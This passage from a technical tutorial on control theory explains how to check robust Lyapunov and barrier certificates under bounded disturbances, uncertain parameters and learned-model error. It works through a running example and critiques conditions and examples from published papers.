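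A usable ψ often follows from the decrease in V without disturbance and a Lipschitz bound on V. Suppose V falls by the fraction k at each step when there is no disturbance, the disturbance adds w to the next state, and V has Lipschitz constant L. Then ψ(w) = L|w| works, and the sublevel set at level b is invariant if |w| ≤ kb/L. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) uses this argument. For a small enough disturbance, trajectories from the larger certified set enter a smaller one in finite time and never leave it. The estimate is conservative because it assumes that w always points in the direction in which V increases fastest.

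A weaker condition is enough if the engineer needs only invariance. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) require V(F(x, w, d)) ≤ ρ for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ, where F is the one-step map, d is an external disturbance and w is the output of an unknown part of the model. The set is then invariant by induction, because every state in it has its successor in it. V may rise near the origin as long as it does not exceed ρ, so this condition holds wherever the one with k and ψ does. It does not prove convergence, which is one reason they pair it with a second inequality on performance. They also exclude a ball from the check because the verifier proves only strict inequalities, but they centre it on the joint origin of x, w and d. The check therefore still covers a state close to zero under a large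 disturbance, which a ball in x alone would have excluded.

### Barriers: the boundary or the whole region

A barrier certificate does not need the state to settle, so a rise near the origin does no harm unless the chosen inequality forbids it. In *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas distinguish a worst-case setting from a stochastic one. For the worst case, Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, gives two conditions, with proofs. Both keep the usual signs of B on the initial and unsafe sets, and they differ in where they restrict its rate of change:

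- over the region: ∇B(x) · f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every state x in the region and every allowed d;
- on the boundary: ∇B(x) · f(x, d) < 0 for every allowed d and every x in the region with B(x) = 0.

The proofs work the same way as without disturbance. Whatever the disturbance, B never increases along a trajectory under the regional condition, and B is decreasing whenever it equals zero under the boundary condition.

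Prajna prefers the regional condition for computation. If two functions satisfy it, so does any weighted average of them, which makes the search for B a convex problem. The boundary condition lacks this property, so the search must be iterative. This difference doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants to check a trained candidate, and the regional condition can be a bad choice under persistent disturbance.

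In the running system, the barrier B = x^2 - 0.7225 is zero at |x| = 0.85. The inward push there is 0.8 · 0.85 - 0.85^3 = 0.0659, so the boundary condition holds for any |d| below about 0.066. With |d| ≤ 0.05, B' is at most -0.027 at the boundary. The interval |x| ≤ 0.85 is therefore invariant, and a system that starts in |x| ≤ 0.5 never reaches the unsafe set |x| ≥ 0.9. The tolerance depends heavily on where the boundary lies. With the same initial and unsafe sets, it is 0.128 at |x| = 0.8, only 0.022 at 0.88, and reaches its maximum of 0.275 at 0.516. This is a good reason to reward a large margin at the boundary, as well as a correct sign, when training a barrier.

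This B fails the regional condition because B' is positive near the origin. No other polynomial works either. At any state with |x| < 0.063, the disturbance can push the state left or right, and B must not increase in either direction, so its slope there must be zero. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere and cannot separate the initial set from the unsafe set, so raising the degree in a sum-of-squares search would not help. A function that is constant at its minimum around the origin does satisfy the condition if it also levels off beyond 0.861, where the state can again move both ways, but few people would think of training one.

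Li and colleagues' inequality h' ≥ -αh, imposed for every d, avoids that problem and still covers a region. With h = 0.7225 - x^2, the worst h' near the origin is -0.0016, while h is about 0.72, so any α above 0.0022 is enough. At the boundary h is zero and so is the right-hand side, so a large α does not weaken the requirement there. The inequality is also more convenient than the equation B(x) = 0 for a solver that works on boxes.

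By contrast, *Piecewise Robust Barrier Tubes for Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Uncertainty* (Kong, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) requires strict change over the whole domain, for both uncertain parameters and noise. No function can satisfy this on a domain with an equilibrium, where every rate of change is zero. The condition suits the paper's method, which follows a bundle of trajectories through a chain of boxes. Its small example is x' = 2x + 3y + u1, y' = -4x + 2y + u2, with both inputs between -50 and 50, x from -110 to -80 and y from -45 to -20. Under the paper's sign convention, B must be positive on the initial set, negative on the unsafe set and increasing everywhere. A linear B is enough, so one can check it by hand at the corners. The printed solution, B = -1263.5 - 11.5x - 5.85y, grows at a rate of at least 12.5, but at (-98, -24), a corner of the unsafe set, it equals +3.9 and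 should be negative. B = -1269 - 11.5x - 5.875y meets all three conditions, with a growth rate of at least 1.25.

Time offers another way round the flat floor. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems*, let the barrier depend on t and require it to be non-increasing over the closed safe set up to a final time T. In the running system x^2 can rise near the origin by at most 0.0016 per time unit, so

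v(x, t) = x^2 - 0.26 - 0.0016t

never increases while |x| ≤ 0.85. It starts below zero on |x| ≤ 0.5 and is non-negative at |x| = 0.85 until t = 289, which proves safety up to then with a polynomial. Li, Wu and colleagues show that such a barrier exists exactly when the system is safe up to time T, provided the initial set is compact, the safe set is open and bounded, and the disturbance enters linearly from a compact convex set. Their proof starts from the worst value that any disturbance could still bring about in the remaining time. This function never increases along a trajectory but may have kinks, so they replace it with a smooth approximation and subtract a small multiple of t to absorb the error. The theorem says nothing about how complicated the barrier might be.

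### Input-to-state safety

All these barriers either withstand the stated disturbance or fail. Input-to-state safety describes what happens in between, where the original safe set is no longer invariant but a slightly larger one is. *Robustness Analysis of Systems’ Safety through a New Notion of Input-to-State Safety* (2017) developed an early version. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, restated the idea for a safe set h ≥ 0 and weakened the barrier inequality by an allowance ι that grows with the disturbance. In its simplest form it reads

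h' ≥ -λh - ι(|d|), with λ > 0.

Let D be an upper bound on |d|, and define η = h + ι(D)/λ. Then η' = h' ≥ -λh - ι(D) = -λη, so if η starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. The set h ≥ -ι(D)/λ is therefore invariant. It grows with D and coincides with the original set h ≥ 0 when D = 0, which *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires explicitly.

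Kolathaya and Ames use a small example to show why a barrier for the undisturbed system is not enough. Let x' = -x + x^2 u, with x ≤ 2 as the safe set. With u = 0, the state decays from 2 and the set is invariant. But if a constant disturbance of 1 enters through u, the state at x = 2 moves outwards at speed 2 and grows without bound. Adding the control -x^2, so that u = -x^2 + d, gives h' = x + x^4 - x^2 d for h = 2 - x, and completing the square shows that this is at least x - d^2/4. For disturbances bounded by D, the guarantee then covers the enlarged set x ≤ 2 + D^2/4, or x ≤ 2.25 for D = 1. This is far from tight, because the velocity at x = 2 is now -18 + 4d, so the original set stays invariant for every disturbance below 4.5.

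The inequality must also hold outside the original safe set, throughout the enlarged set. In the running example, enlarging the set works for small intervals but fails for large ones. The interval |x| ≤ 0.05 is invariant for |d| up to 0.04. If |d| can reach 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, the state can drift to |x| = 0.063, 0.128 or 0.276, but no further. The interval |x| ≤ 0.85 is invariant for |d| up to 0.066. If |d| can reach 0.07, no enlargement helps, because the inward push weakens further out and the state can grow without bound.

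The property also does not guarantee that the enlarged set is acceptable. Kolathaya and Ames find the global version less interesting because a large disturbance allows states far inside the unsafe zone. An engineer who knows D can turn the result into an ordinary safety proof by checking that the enlarged set does not overlap the real unsafe set. If it does, the engineer can start from a smaller set h ≥ 0. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adopts the enlarged set for walking robots because strict invariance may not hold under bounded errors in the control input. The disturbance adds to u in both that paper and Kolathaya and Ames's work. A shove to the robot's torso may not act like an error in the motor commands, in which case it would need its own term in the inequality.

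## Writing uncertain quantities into the solver's formula

The solver needs a single formula that describes every possible violation. For the running system and the shell from |x| = 0.07 to |x| = 0.85, a violation consists of three numbers x, p and d with

0.07 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.85, 0.8 ≤ p ≤ 1.2, |d| ≤ 0.05, -p x^2 + x^4 + x d ≥ 0.

If no such numbers exist, V decreases throughout the shell for all allowed p and d. The engineer can give the solver this formula unchanged, replace d with its worst value, or check only the corners of the uncertainty set. The shorter formulas leave the solver fewer variables to search, but they are equivalent to the full formula only if p and d enter the condition in a suitable way.

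### Keeping the unknowns as variables

The full formula is exact by definition, whether p appears inside a sine or multiplies d. Kong and colleagues state their barrier condition in this form, for all states x and all vectors u, where u contains both the parameters and the disturbances.

dReal takes the formula directly, and a set that is not a box only adds an inequality, such as d1^2 + d2^2 ≤ D^2 for a ball. With alpha-beta-CROWN, which accepts only boxes, any other limit has to appear in reverse as an alternative to the condition, just as V(x) > c did for sublevel sets. For their one-step condition with a disturbance w, Li and colleagues have the verifier prove

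(V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 - k)V(x) + ψ(w) and f(x, w) is in the box) or V(x) > ρ or ψ(w) > v

over a box of states and disturbances. The last alternative excuses disturbances that are in the box but not in the admissible set. In the running system only the inner edge of the shell needs this treatment: the verifier has to prove "V' < 0 or |x| < 0.07" for x from -0.85 to 0.85. Even that is avoidable here, because changing the signs of x and d together leaves V' the same. It is enough to check x from 0.07 to 0.85.

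Some unknowns cannot be bounded by a box. In the work of Junnarkar and colleagues, the signal w from the unmodelled part of the system is in general unbounded, so they compute it from x, d and some auxiliary parameters, using a differentiable formula based on what they know about that part. The same method can describe a disc of disturbances using parameters that range over a box. Setting d = (r cos θ, r sin θ), with r between 0 and 0.1 and θ between 0 and 2π, produces exactly the points of the disc, so the solver's formula needs no extra alternative.

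### Replacing a disturbance by its worst case

Suppose the disturbance is added to the dynamics through a matrix G, so that x' = f(x) + G d. Then

V' = ∇V · f(x) + y · d, where y = G^T ∇V.

Only the last term contains d, and it is linear in d. Its largest value when d has norm at most D is D times the dual norm of y, which is the largest value of y · d when d has norm at most 1. If the set of allowed d is a ball, y · d is largest when d points along y, and the dual norm is the ordinary length of y. If the set is a box with the same limit for each component, each component of the worst d has the same sign as that component of y, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of y's components.

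Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use the ball version with a limit ε(x) that may vary with the state, as it would for a friction force that grows with speed. They check that ∇V · f(x) + ε(x)|G^T ∇V| is sufficiently negative, and they call this stronger than the original condition, which is true for one particular disturbance signal. The two conditions are equivalent if the certificate has to hold for every signal within the limit, because at each state some allowed d reaches the worst value.

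This equivalence holds only if the disturbance enters linearly, its set is a ball or box of the norm used, and its limit does not depend on the other unknowns. If strong wind occurs only with a light payload, removing d on its own makes the check also cover strong wind with a heavy payload. The check remains sound but may reject a good certificate. Leaving out G has a similar effect. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a unicycle follows a path, and the disturbance acts on the heading error but not on the distance from the path. If the gradient of V is (3, 4), with the heading-error component second, and the limit is 0.1, the worst-case term is 0.4, whereas the full gradient would give 0.5.

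In the running system y is just x, and removing d gives

0.07 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.85, 0.8 ≤ p ≤ 1.2, -p x^2 + x^4 + 0.05|x| ≥ 0.

We can also remove the parameter from the formula, because its smallest value gives the largest V' at every state. This leaves the worst-case V' from the previous section, -0.8x^2 + x^4 + 0.05|x|. Its highest value in the shell is -0.0004, at |x| = 0.07, so there is no violation.

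The length of y is not differentiable at y = 0, which matters to a verifier that relies on smoothness. Wei and colleagues' verifier uses Taylor expansions, and they had to derive a separate bound for the decrease condition, partly because of this norm. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN supports the absolute value and the square root. A solver restricted to polynomials can avoid the square root because, with a = ∇V · f(x), the inequality a + D|y| ≥ 0 is equivalent to "a ≥ 0 or D^2 |y|^2 ≥ a^2".

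A cruder version replaces the length of the gradient with a constant. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, work with a learned model whose error has a known bound. They take a constant M larger than the length of ∇V anywhere in the region and choose β larger than M times the error bound. Their dReal query is the one Chang and colleagues use, but with V' computed from the learned model and V' ≥ 0 replaced by V' ≥ -β. This keeps the formula simple, but it applies the margin needed at the steepest gradient to every state. In the running system the gradient is largest at |x| = 0.85, so β has to be at least 0.85 · 0.05 = 0.0425, and the check fails for |x| below 0.239, whereas a check using the exact worst case fails only below 0.063. Close to the origin, the cruder version fails for any model that is at rest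 there, because V' tends to zero and cannot stay below -β. To keep β small, Zhou and colleagues add the length of the gradient to the training loss.

### Checking only the corners

Suppose that, for each fixed state x, the condition is a convex function of the unknowns, meaning that its value at a weighted average of two points is never above the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of the corners, so the function reaches its largest value at a corner. The solver then needs to check only the corners, with x as the only variable.

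The running system has four corners, given by p = 0.8 or 1.2 and d = -0.05 or 0.05. Substituting them gives four queries in x alone, which can be combined into one that tests whether any of the four expressions reaches zero. Only the corner with p = 0.8 and d = 0.05 matters for positive x, and only the one with p = 0.8 and d = -0.05 matters for negative x. Wei and colleagues recommend substituting corners when the parameters enter the dynamics linearly and range over a polytope. Otherwise, they let the solver branch over states and parameters together.

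The corners may also depend on the state. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) lets an additive disturbance take any weighted average of the values of finitely many functions of x at the current state. The barrier condition is linear in the disturbance, so checking it for each function is enough. This suits a disturbance estimated from data, which may be small in one part of the workspace and large in another.

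Even simple dynamics can make V' nonconvex in the unknowns, and a check of the corners alone can then pass an invalid certificate. For example, if x' = -θ^2 x with θ between -1 and 1, and V = x^2/2, then V' = -θ^2 x^2. This equals -x^2 at both corners but 0 at θ = 0, where the state does not move and V does not decrease. For a barrier condition of the form h' ≥ -αh, the corner check instead requires h' to be concave in the unknowns. An expression that is linear in the unknowns satisfies both requirements.

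On a box, it is enough for the expression to satisfy the weaker property of being convex in each unknown separately, so it may contain products of different unknowns. Moving one coordinate at a time to its worse end never lowers the value and leads to a corner. This argument fails on other polytopes. For example, the product p1 p2 is zero at all three corners of the triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) but equals 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5). Tightening a box into a polytope to exclude impossible combinations can therefore make a corner check unsound.

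If the condition is linear in the unknowns and they range over a box, listing the corners is unnecessary. Each unknown contributes at most its central value times its coefficient, plus its half-width times the absolute value of that coefficient. For p between 0.8 and 1.2, this gives -x^2 + 0.2x^2 = -0.8x^2, the same result as before. With ten unknowns, one expression with ten absolute values replaces 1,024 corner checks.

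A ball has no corners, so a polygon that encloses it can be used instead. The smallest regular octagon that encloses a disc of radius 0.1 has its corners 0.108 from the center, so it overstates the worst case by at most about 8%. The polygon must enclose the disc, because one drawn inside would leave out some disturbances.

### One-step maps, where the disturbance enters V

In continuous time, the disturbance d multiplies the gradient of V, so the condition is linear in d. In discrete time, the condition contains V(f(x) + d), which is generally neither linear nor convex in d if V is a neural network. V(f(x) + d) may then be largest between the corners of the disturbance set, and checking only the corners would miss this.

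However, checking only the corners is exact if V is convex, because V(f(x) + d) is then convex in d. Quadratic functions are convex, as are networks built to be convex in their input. The same holds for uncertain parameters if the next state is linear in them. For a general network, the safe choice is to keep d as a variable, as Li and colleagues do.

The alternative is the Lipschitz bound from the previous section, which replaces V(f(x) + d) by V(f(x)) + L|d|, where L limits the slope of V. This removes the disturbance variable from the formula but adds a constant that makes the check more conservative. Take the one-step map x + 0.1(-p x + x^3 + d) with V = x^2/2, where the disturbance moves the next state by at most 0.005. If y is the next state without disturbance, the exact worst value of V is (|y| + 0.005)^2/2, and V decreases for |x| between 0.063 and 0.861, the same limits as in continuous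 time. On |x| ≤ 0.85 the steepest slope is L = 0.85, so the Lipschitz bound adds 0.00425 at every state. Near the origin V itself is smaller than that, and the check fails for |x| below 0.244. This makes the inner set almost four times as wide as necessary.

Giving each part of the region its own L removes most of this loss. For |x| ≤ 0.1 the slope is at most 0.1, and with L = 0.1 the check succeeds down to |x| = 0.081. The slope bound must hold along the whole segment from f(x) to f(x) + d, part of which may lie outside the piece containing x, or even outside the checked region. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant in the same way for barriers, to bound how far h at the actual next state falls below h at the predicted one. It requires the bounds on this shortfall to hold over the whole operating region and for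 every possible disturbance.

### Multipliers for sum-of-squares programs

The sum-of-squares proof in the first section used a multiplier to restrict the inequality to a sublevel set. This technique, called the S-procedure, also works for limits on the unknowns. Suppose a limit is written as g ≥ 0, and q is the polynomial that should be non-negative wherever the limit holds. If the program finds a sum of squares μ such that q - μg is also a sum of squares, then q ≥ μg ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0.

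The classical version, as *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) explains, concerns quadratic functions and uses a non-negative number as the multiplier. The generalised version handles several polynomial limits, each with its own multiplier. For an equation g = 0, any polynomial can be the multiplier, even one that changes sign. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) gives the reason in a line: the multiplier term vanishes wherever the equation holds. This is useful for barrier conditions on a boundary. In the running system,

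0.8x^2 - x^4 = 0.05599 + (0.0775 - x^2)(x^2 - 0.7225),

so the left side equals 0.05599 on the boundary |x| = 0.85, although the multiplier 0.0775 - x^2 is positive near the origin and negative further out.

The full query for the running system has a proof short enough to print:

-V' = x^2 (p - 0.8) + (1 + 6x^2)(0.0025 - d^2) + (0.75 + 0.2x^2)(x^2 - 0.0049)(0.7225 - x^2) + R(x, d).

The first three terms are non-negative within the limits on p, d and x. The remainder, R, is a quadratic in d with leading coefficient 1 + 6x^2, and its discriminant shows that it is positive for every x and d. V' is therefore negative throughout the shell. The upper limit p ≤ 1.2 does not appear because a larger p only makes the condition on V' easier to satisfy.

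With a multiplier μ on d, completing the square bounds the disturbance's contribution by x^2/(4μ) + 0.0025μ. The true worst case, given by the dual norm, is 0.05|x|. The two agree only when μ = 10|x|, which is not a polynomial, so the program can only approximate it. No constant works here, because the proof needs a μ between 0.44 and 1.12 at |x| = 0.07 and between 3.9 and 18.5 at |x| = 0.85. The polynomial 1 + 6x^2 meets both requirements. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) optimises the multiplier separately at each state for a disturbance confined to a ball. The best value is the length of the vector that multiplies the disturbance, divided by twice the radius of the ball, which is |x|/0.1 in the running system. Substituting this value gives the dual-norm term exactly.

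If the multipliers may depend on all the unknowns as well as the state, the program grows quickly. Wang (2026), in *Restricted-Multiplier Positivstellensätze for Polynomial Optimization with Affine Parameters*, shows that multipliers in x alone are enough if the condition and all the limits are linear in the unknowns for each fixed x, the condition holds strictly, and certificates of the same restricted form bound the variables. The limit on d should therefore be written as 0.05 - d ≥ 0 and 0.05 + d ≥ 0 instead of 0.0025 - d^2 ≥ 0. With four states, four unknowns and squares of quadratic polynomials, the restriction shrinks the largest matrix in the program from 45 rows to 15. In most of Wang's numerical tests, it caused little or no loss of accuracy. For conditions that are matrix inequalities, however, the theorem can fail with two or more unknowns.

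Kong and colleagues avoid sums of squares by multiplying products of the linear limits by non-negative numbers, which leads to a linear program. For the corrected barrier in their small example, B = -1269 - 11.5x - 5.875y, the proof is

B' = 0.5(x + 110) + 46.25(-20 - y) + 11.5(50 - u1) + 5.875(50 - u2) + 1.25.

Every bracket is non-negative within the limits, which confirms the minimum growth rate of 1.25. The numbers in front of the last two brackets are the absolute values of the coefficients of u1 and u2 in B'. They add up to the dual-norm term for a box when each is multiplied by the limit 50.

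### Mismatched norms

A statement such as "the disturbance is at most 0.1" is incomplete until it names the norm. For a gradient of (3, 4) and a disturbance that acts on both components, the worst case depends on what the statement means:

| Meaning of "at most 0.1" | Worst disturbance | Worst-case term |
|---|---|---|
| each component (box) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 · (3 + 4) = 0.7 |
| length (ball) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 · 5 = 0.5 |
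| sum of absolute values (diamond) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 · 4 = 0.4 |

Suppose V falls at a rate of 0.6 without disturbance. If sensor specifications limit each component separately but the formula uses the ball, the check computes -0.6 + 0.5 = -0.1 and passes. The real worst case is -0.6 + 0.7 = +0.1, so V can increase. Using the box when the disturbance is limited to the ball only makes the check too strict. A more tempting error is to measure the gradient in the same norm as the disturbance. For a box, this means using the gradient's largest component, which gives 0.4 and misses almost half of the true effect of 0.7.

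If a tool needs a bound on the vector's length but the engineer has a limit for each component, the engineer can multiply that limit by the square root of the number of components to get the radius. For two components this gives 0.1414 · 5 = 0.707, slightly above the exact 0.7. If the components have different units or limits, it is better to keep a box and add up each limit times the absolute value of its gradient component.

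Boxes can also replace balls in the description of the states. Wei and colleagues made this change when they compared their verifier with alpha-beta-CROWN, which accepts only linear constraints in the problem definition. (Li and colleagues get round this limit by computing the nonlinear expression as an output of the function under test.) For the decrease condition, the ball excluded around the origin became a box whose half-width equals the ball's radius. The box contains the ball and, in eight dimensions, has 63 times its volume, so alpha-beta-CROWN had fewer states to check. Wei and colleagues chose the larger region to favour the competing tool in a comparison of running times, but in an actual proof it would leave states unchecked. A proof stays valid only if the replacement enlarges a set that the check must cover or shrinks a set that it leaves out.

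### Contradictory assumptions

If the limits in the formula contradict each other, no point satisfies them, and the solver correctly reports that no violation exists. It would do so for any V. Suppose someone swaps the two ends of the interval for p and writes p ≥ 1.2 and p ≤ 0.8. Then

-1 = 2.5(p - 1.2) + 2.5(0.8 - p),

which is a valid multiplier proof that -1 is non-negative. Wang's positivity theorems explicitly allow the set of admissible points to be empty, and in that case they guarantee a certificate for every polynomial of the right form, true or false. Li and colleagues assume in their theorem that the set of admissible disturbances is not empty, but the formula they give the verifier does not test this. If a user enters v = -0.005 instead of 0.005, the alternative ψ(w) > v holds for every w whenever ψ is non-negative, and the verifier accepts any certificate.

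The simplest test is to delete the inequality that expresses the violation and check that the solver can find a point that satisfies the remaining assumptions. A "δ-sat" answer is not enough, because the point may satisfy only the loosened limits, so the engineer should substitute it into the original ones. The nominal values often work. In the running system, x = 0.5, p = 1 and d = 0 satisfy all the assumptions.

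This test misses two kinds of error. First, the assumptions may have solutions at some states but not at others. Suppose a fitted disturbance limit is ε(x) = 0.05 - 0.1|x|, which is negative for |x| > 0.5. No d satisfies |d| ≤ ε(x) there, so every state beyond 0.5 passes the certificate check, including those beyond 1 from which the undisturbed system diverges. The test still finds a solution closer to the origin. A separate query for a state with ε(x) < 0 detects this error.

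Second, the uncertainty set may be smaller than the engineer intended without being empty, for instance because of a misplaced decimal point. The engineer can detect this by giving the solver a claim known to be false. The decrease condition for the running system holds only up to |x| = 0.861, so if the engineer extends the shell to 0.87, the solver must report a violation. A violation at x = 0.87 requires both p below about 0.814 and d above about 0.037, where each threshold assumes the other quantity takes its worst value. If someone has entered 0.005 instead of 0.05 as the limit on d, the solver finds no violation. The same test catches an alternative with the wrong sign, which would make the solver skip the admissible points and check only the others.

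## Bounding the error of a learned or simplified model

So far, the form of the dynamics was known and only a few numbers were uncertain. Often the engineer has only a model m(x) of the true closed-loop dynamics f(x), either fitted to data or simplified because the true equations were too complicated for the solver. A model error bound is a number e such that |f(x) - m(x)| ≤ e for every state x in a stated region.

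### From the model to the true system

The true state satisfies x' = m(x) + w, where w = f(x) - m(x). While the state is in the region, w is never longer than e. The check can therefore treat the model error as one more disturbance and require V' < 0 for every w within the bound.

The error bound holds only while the state is in the region, but it can be used without circularity to prove that the state stays there, because the solver's inequality is checked at individual states rather than along trajectories. At each x in the region, f(x) is one of the velocities m(x) + w covered by the check, so ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever the check passed. Suppose the set V ≤ c lies entirely in the region. For a true trajectory to leave the set, V would have to rise above c from a state still in the set, where V' < 0. Trajectories that start in the set therefore stay in it, and the error bound applies to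 them for all time.

As in the ordinary check, the whole sublevel set must lie inside the region. Suppose the matrix A2 from the two-matrix example is an accurate model only on the square where |x1| and |x2| are at most 1.5. The function x1^2 + 10 x2^2 decreases along trajectories everywhere in the square, but its sublevel sets fit inside only up to level 2.25. The trajectory from (0, 1), where the function equals 10, leaves the square. Zhou and colleagues state a lemma that every set of states in the region with V ≤ c is a region of attraction. The lemma needs the added condition that the whole sublevel set lies inside the region.

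For a one-step map, the error bound has to hold only at the state where the step starts. If m(x) + w lies in the sublevel set for every allowed w, the true next state does too, and the same argument applies to the next step.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, prove without a certificate that every trajectory of the true system is also a trajectory of the model with disturbance w. They define a trajectory as staying in the region for the whole time considered, so their safety result does not cover a motion that leaves the region and comes back into the unsafe set. An invariant sublevel set or a barrier would rule out such a motion. They also show that a physical disturbance of size D adds to the model error e, so the disturbance in the check has to range up to e + D.

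### A bound from samples

Suppose the engineer can measure the true velocity f at chosen states. Zhou and colleagues derive an error bound from such samples. Let every state be within distance r of a sampled one, let a be the worst error at any sample, and let K_f and K_m be Lipschitz constants of the system and the model, meaning that neither changes by more than its constant times the distance moved. If y is the sample nearest to x, then

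f(x) - m(x) = [f(x) - f(y)] + [f(y) - m(y)] + [m(y) - m(x)],

and the three brackets are at most K_f r, a and K_m r in size. Hence e = K_f r + a + K_m r.

In this example, the unknown true system is the nominal x' = -x + x^3, and the fitted model is m(x) = -0.98x + 0.97x^3. On |x| ≤ 0.9, the steepest slopes are K_f = 1.43 for the true system and K_m = 1.38 for the model. With 180 samples at the midpoints of intervals of width 0.01, the largest distance to the nearest sample is r = 0.005, and the largest error at a sample is a = 0.0063. The error bound is therefore 2.81 · 0.005 + 0.0063 = 0.0203, and with V = x^2/2 the check passes for |x| from 0.021 to 0.9.

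The true error never exceeds 0.0063, so the bound is more than three times too large. The bound is this loose because the formula adds the two slopes, although a good model rises and falls together with the system. The slope of the difference f - m is at most 0.053 here and would contribute only 0.0003, but the engineer cannot compute that slope without knowing f.

Zhou and colleagues apply the bound to a unicycle that steers along a circular path. The state consists of the distance from the path and the heading error, and the controller sets the turning rate u. They learn the velocity as a function of state and input together, so r measures distance in three dimensions. Their constants are K_f = 45, K_m = 108, r = 0.0001 and a = 0.007:

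(45 + 108) · 0.0001 + 0.007 = 0.0223.

The gradient of V has norm at most 4.43, so the error can raise V' by at most 4.43 · 0.0223 = 0.099. The solver had verified that V' stays below -0.1 on the model, so V also decreases on the true system, though only about 1% of the margin remains.

The states fill a disc of radius 0.8 and the input ranges from -5 to 5, so the set to be sampled has a volume of 20.1. At a sampling distance of 0.0001, each sample covers a ball with a volume of 4.2 · 10^-12. Covering the whole set therefore takes at least 4.8 trillion samples, which a sensor taking a thousand readings a second would need 150 years to collect. Sampling only the inputs that the final controller chooses would reduce the number to about half a billion, but that controller is not yet known when the model is trained.

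Zhou and colleagues give no sample count for the unicycle, but they used 9 million points for an oscillator with two state variables and no input. Spreading that many points on a grid over the unicycle's states and inputs would give r = 0.011 and an error bound of 1.7, and the required margin would be 7.7 instead of 0.1. Their inverted pendulum is a more extreme case. With r = 0.00005, the numbers again fit just within the margin (0.0196 against 0.02), but achieving that distance would require nearly 4 quadrillion samples.

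Zhou and colleagues describe their experiments as ideal in the appendix. The data came from solving known differential equations, without noise, and they acknowledge that real measurements are noisy and that many data points can be hard to obtain. They also tested the finished certificates on the true equations and found them valid in all three examples, so the certificates are probably right. However, the sampling argument could not have established this for a physical unicycle.

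The method also assumes that the constant K_f is known, and in the experiments it comes from the derivatives of the true equations. Samples alone cannot provide an upper bound on K_f, because the steepest slope between any two of them is only a lower bound. Using one constant for the whole region requires more samples than necessary. For a unicycle moving at unit speed, the slope of the heading equation with respect to distance from the path is 25 at the edge of the disc but 1 on the path. Dividing the region into pieces, each with its own constant and sampling distance, would eliminate most of the samples near the path.

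If each measured velocity may be wrong by ν, the true error at a sample can exceed the measured one by ν, so e must grow by ν. Few sensors measure velocity directly, so ν usually includes the error of computing it from two positions a short time h apart. For x' = -x + x^3 on |x| ≤ 0.9, that error is at most 0.28h, because the acceleration never exceeds 0.55. A position sensor error of up to 0.0001 adds at most 0.0002/h. The first term grows with h and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest at h = 0.027, where ν = 0.015. This raises the bound from 0.0203 to 0.035.

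### The ball around the origin

A constant error bound always leaves a gap around the target where the check fails, as any persistent disturbance does. In the fitted example, the check fails below |x| = 0.021, although the true system converges to zero. Zhou and colleagues have the solver skip a ball around the origin and close the gap with assumptions. They assume that the linearised dynamics of the true system are known and that a quadratic Lyapunov function based on them proves convergence from every state in the ball. They also assume that a sublevel set of the neural V encloses the ball and lies within the region of attraction that the quadratic function proves.

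The known linearisation is necessary because a small bound on the model's error does not bound the error in its slope. Let the model be m(x) = -x and the true dynamics be f(x) = -x + 0.002 sin(1000x). The two never differ by more than 0.002, but the slope of f at the origin is +1, so the origin is unstable and the true state settles at a different equilibrium nearby.

The linearisation alone does not determine how far convergence extends. That also requires a bound on the nonlinear terms, which Zhou and colleagues do not compute. The local argument also has to cover the whole ball that the solver skipped. Their assumptions describe a ball of radius 0.1, but their printed query skips the states whose squared coordinates sum to less than 0.1, a disc of radius 0.316 that covers about 16% of the unicycle's region.

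Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, replace the assumption with a calculation. They linearise the identified closed loop at the origin and look for a quadratic function z^T P z that decreases along the linear part. A bound on the second derivatives then limits how much the nonlinear part can offset this decrease. This gives a radius within which the quadratic function still decreases, which in turn sets the maximum radius of the skipped ball. For a chaotic system stabilised by a neural controller, the skipped ball had radius 0.1, below the maximum of 0.83.

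Two steps of this calculation fall short of a proof. Hu and colleagues estimate the bound on the second derivatives by sampling, although interval arithmetic could supply a rigorous one. They also compute the bound only over the skipped ball, then use it outside that ball. For the nominal system, the second derivative is 6x, which has magnitude at most 0.6 on |x| ≤ 0.1. With this value, the formula implies that x^2 decreases for all |x| up to 3.3, but it actually grows beyond |x| = 1. Bounding the second derivatives over a larger ball fixes this second problem. The larger ball must contain a sublevel set of the quadratic function that encloses the skipped ball, so its radius is that of the skipped ball times the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P.

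An error bound that shrinks towards the target avoids the gap altogether. In the fitted example, f - m = -0.02x + 0.03x^3, which is at most 0.02|x| in size on the region. With this bound,

V' ≤ -x^2 (0.96 - 0.97x^2),

which is negative on |x| ≤ 0.9 except at the origin. To obtain such a bound, the engineer has to know that f and m agree at the origin and that their slopes differ by little, or else know the form of the equations.

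### Certified closeness to known equations

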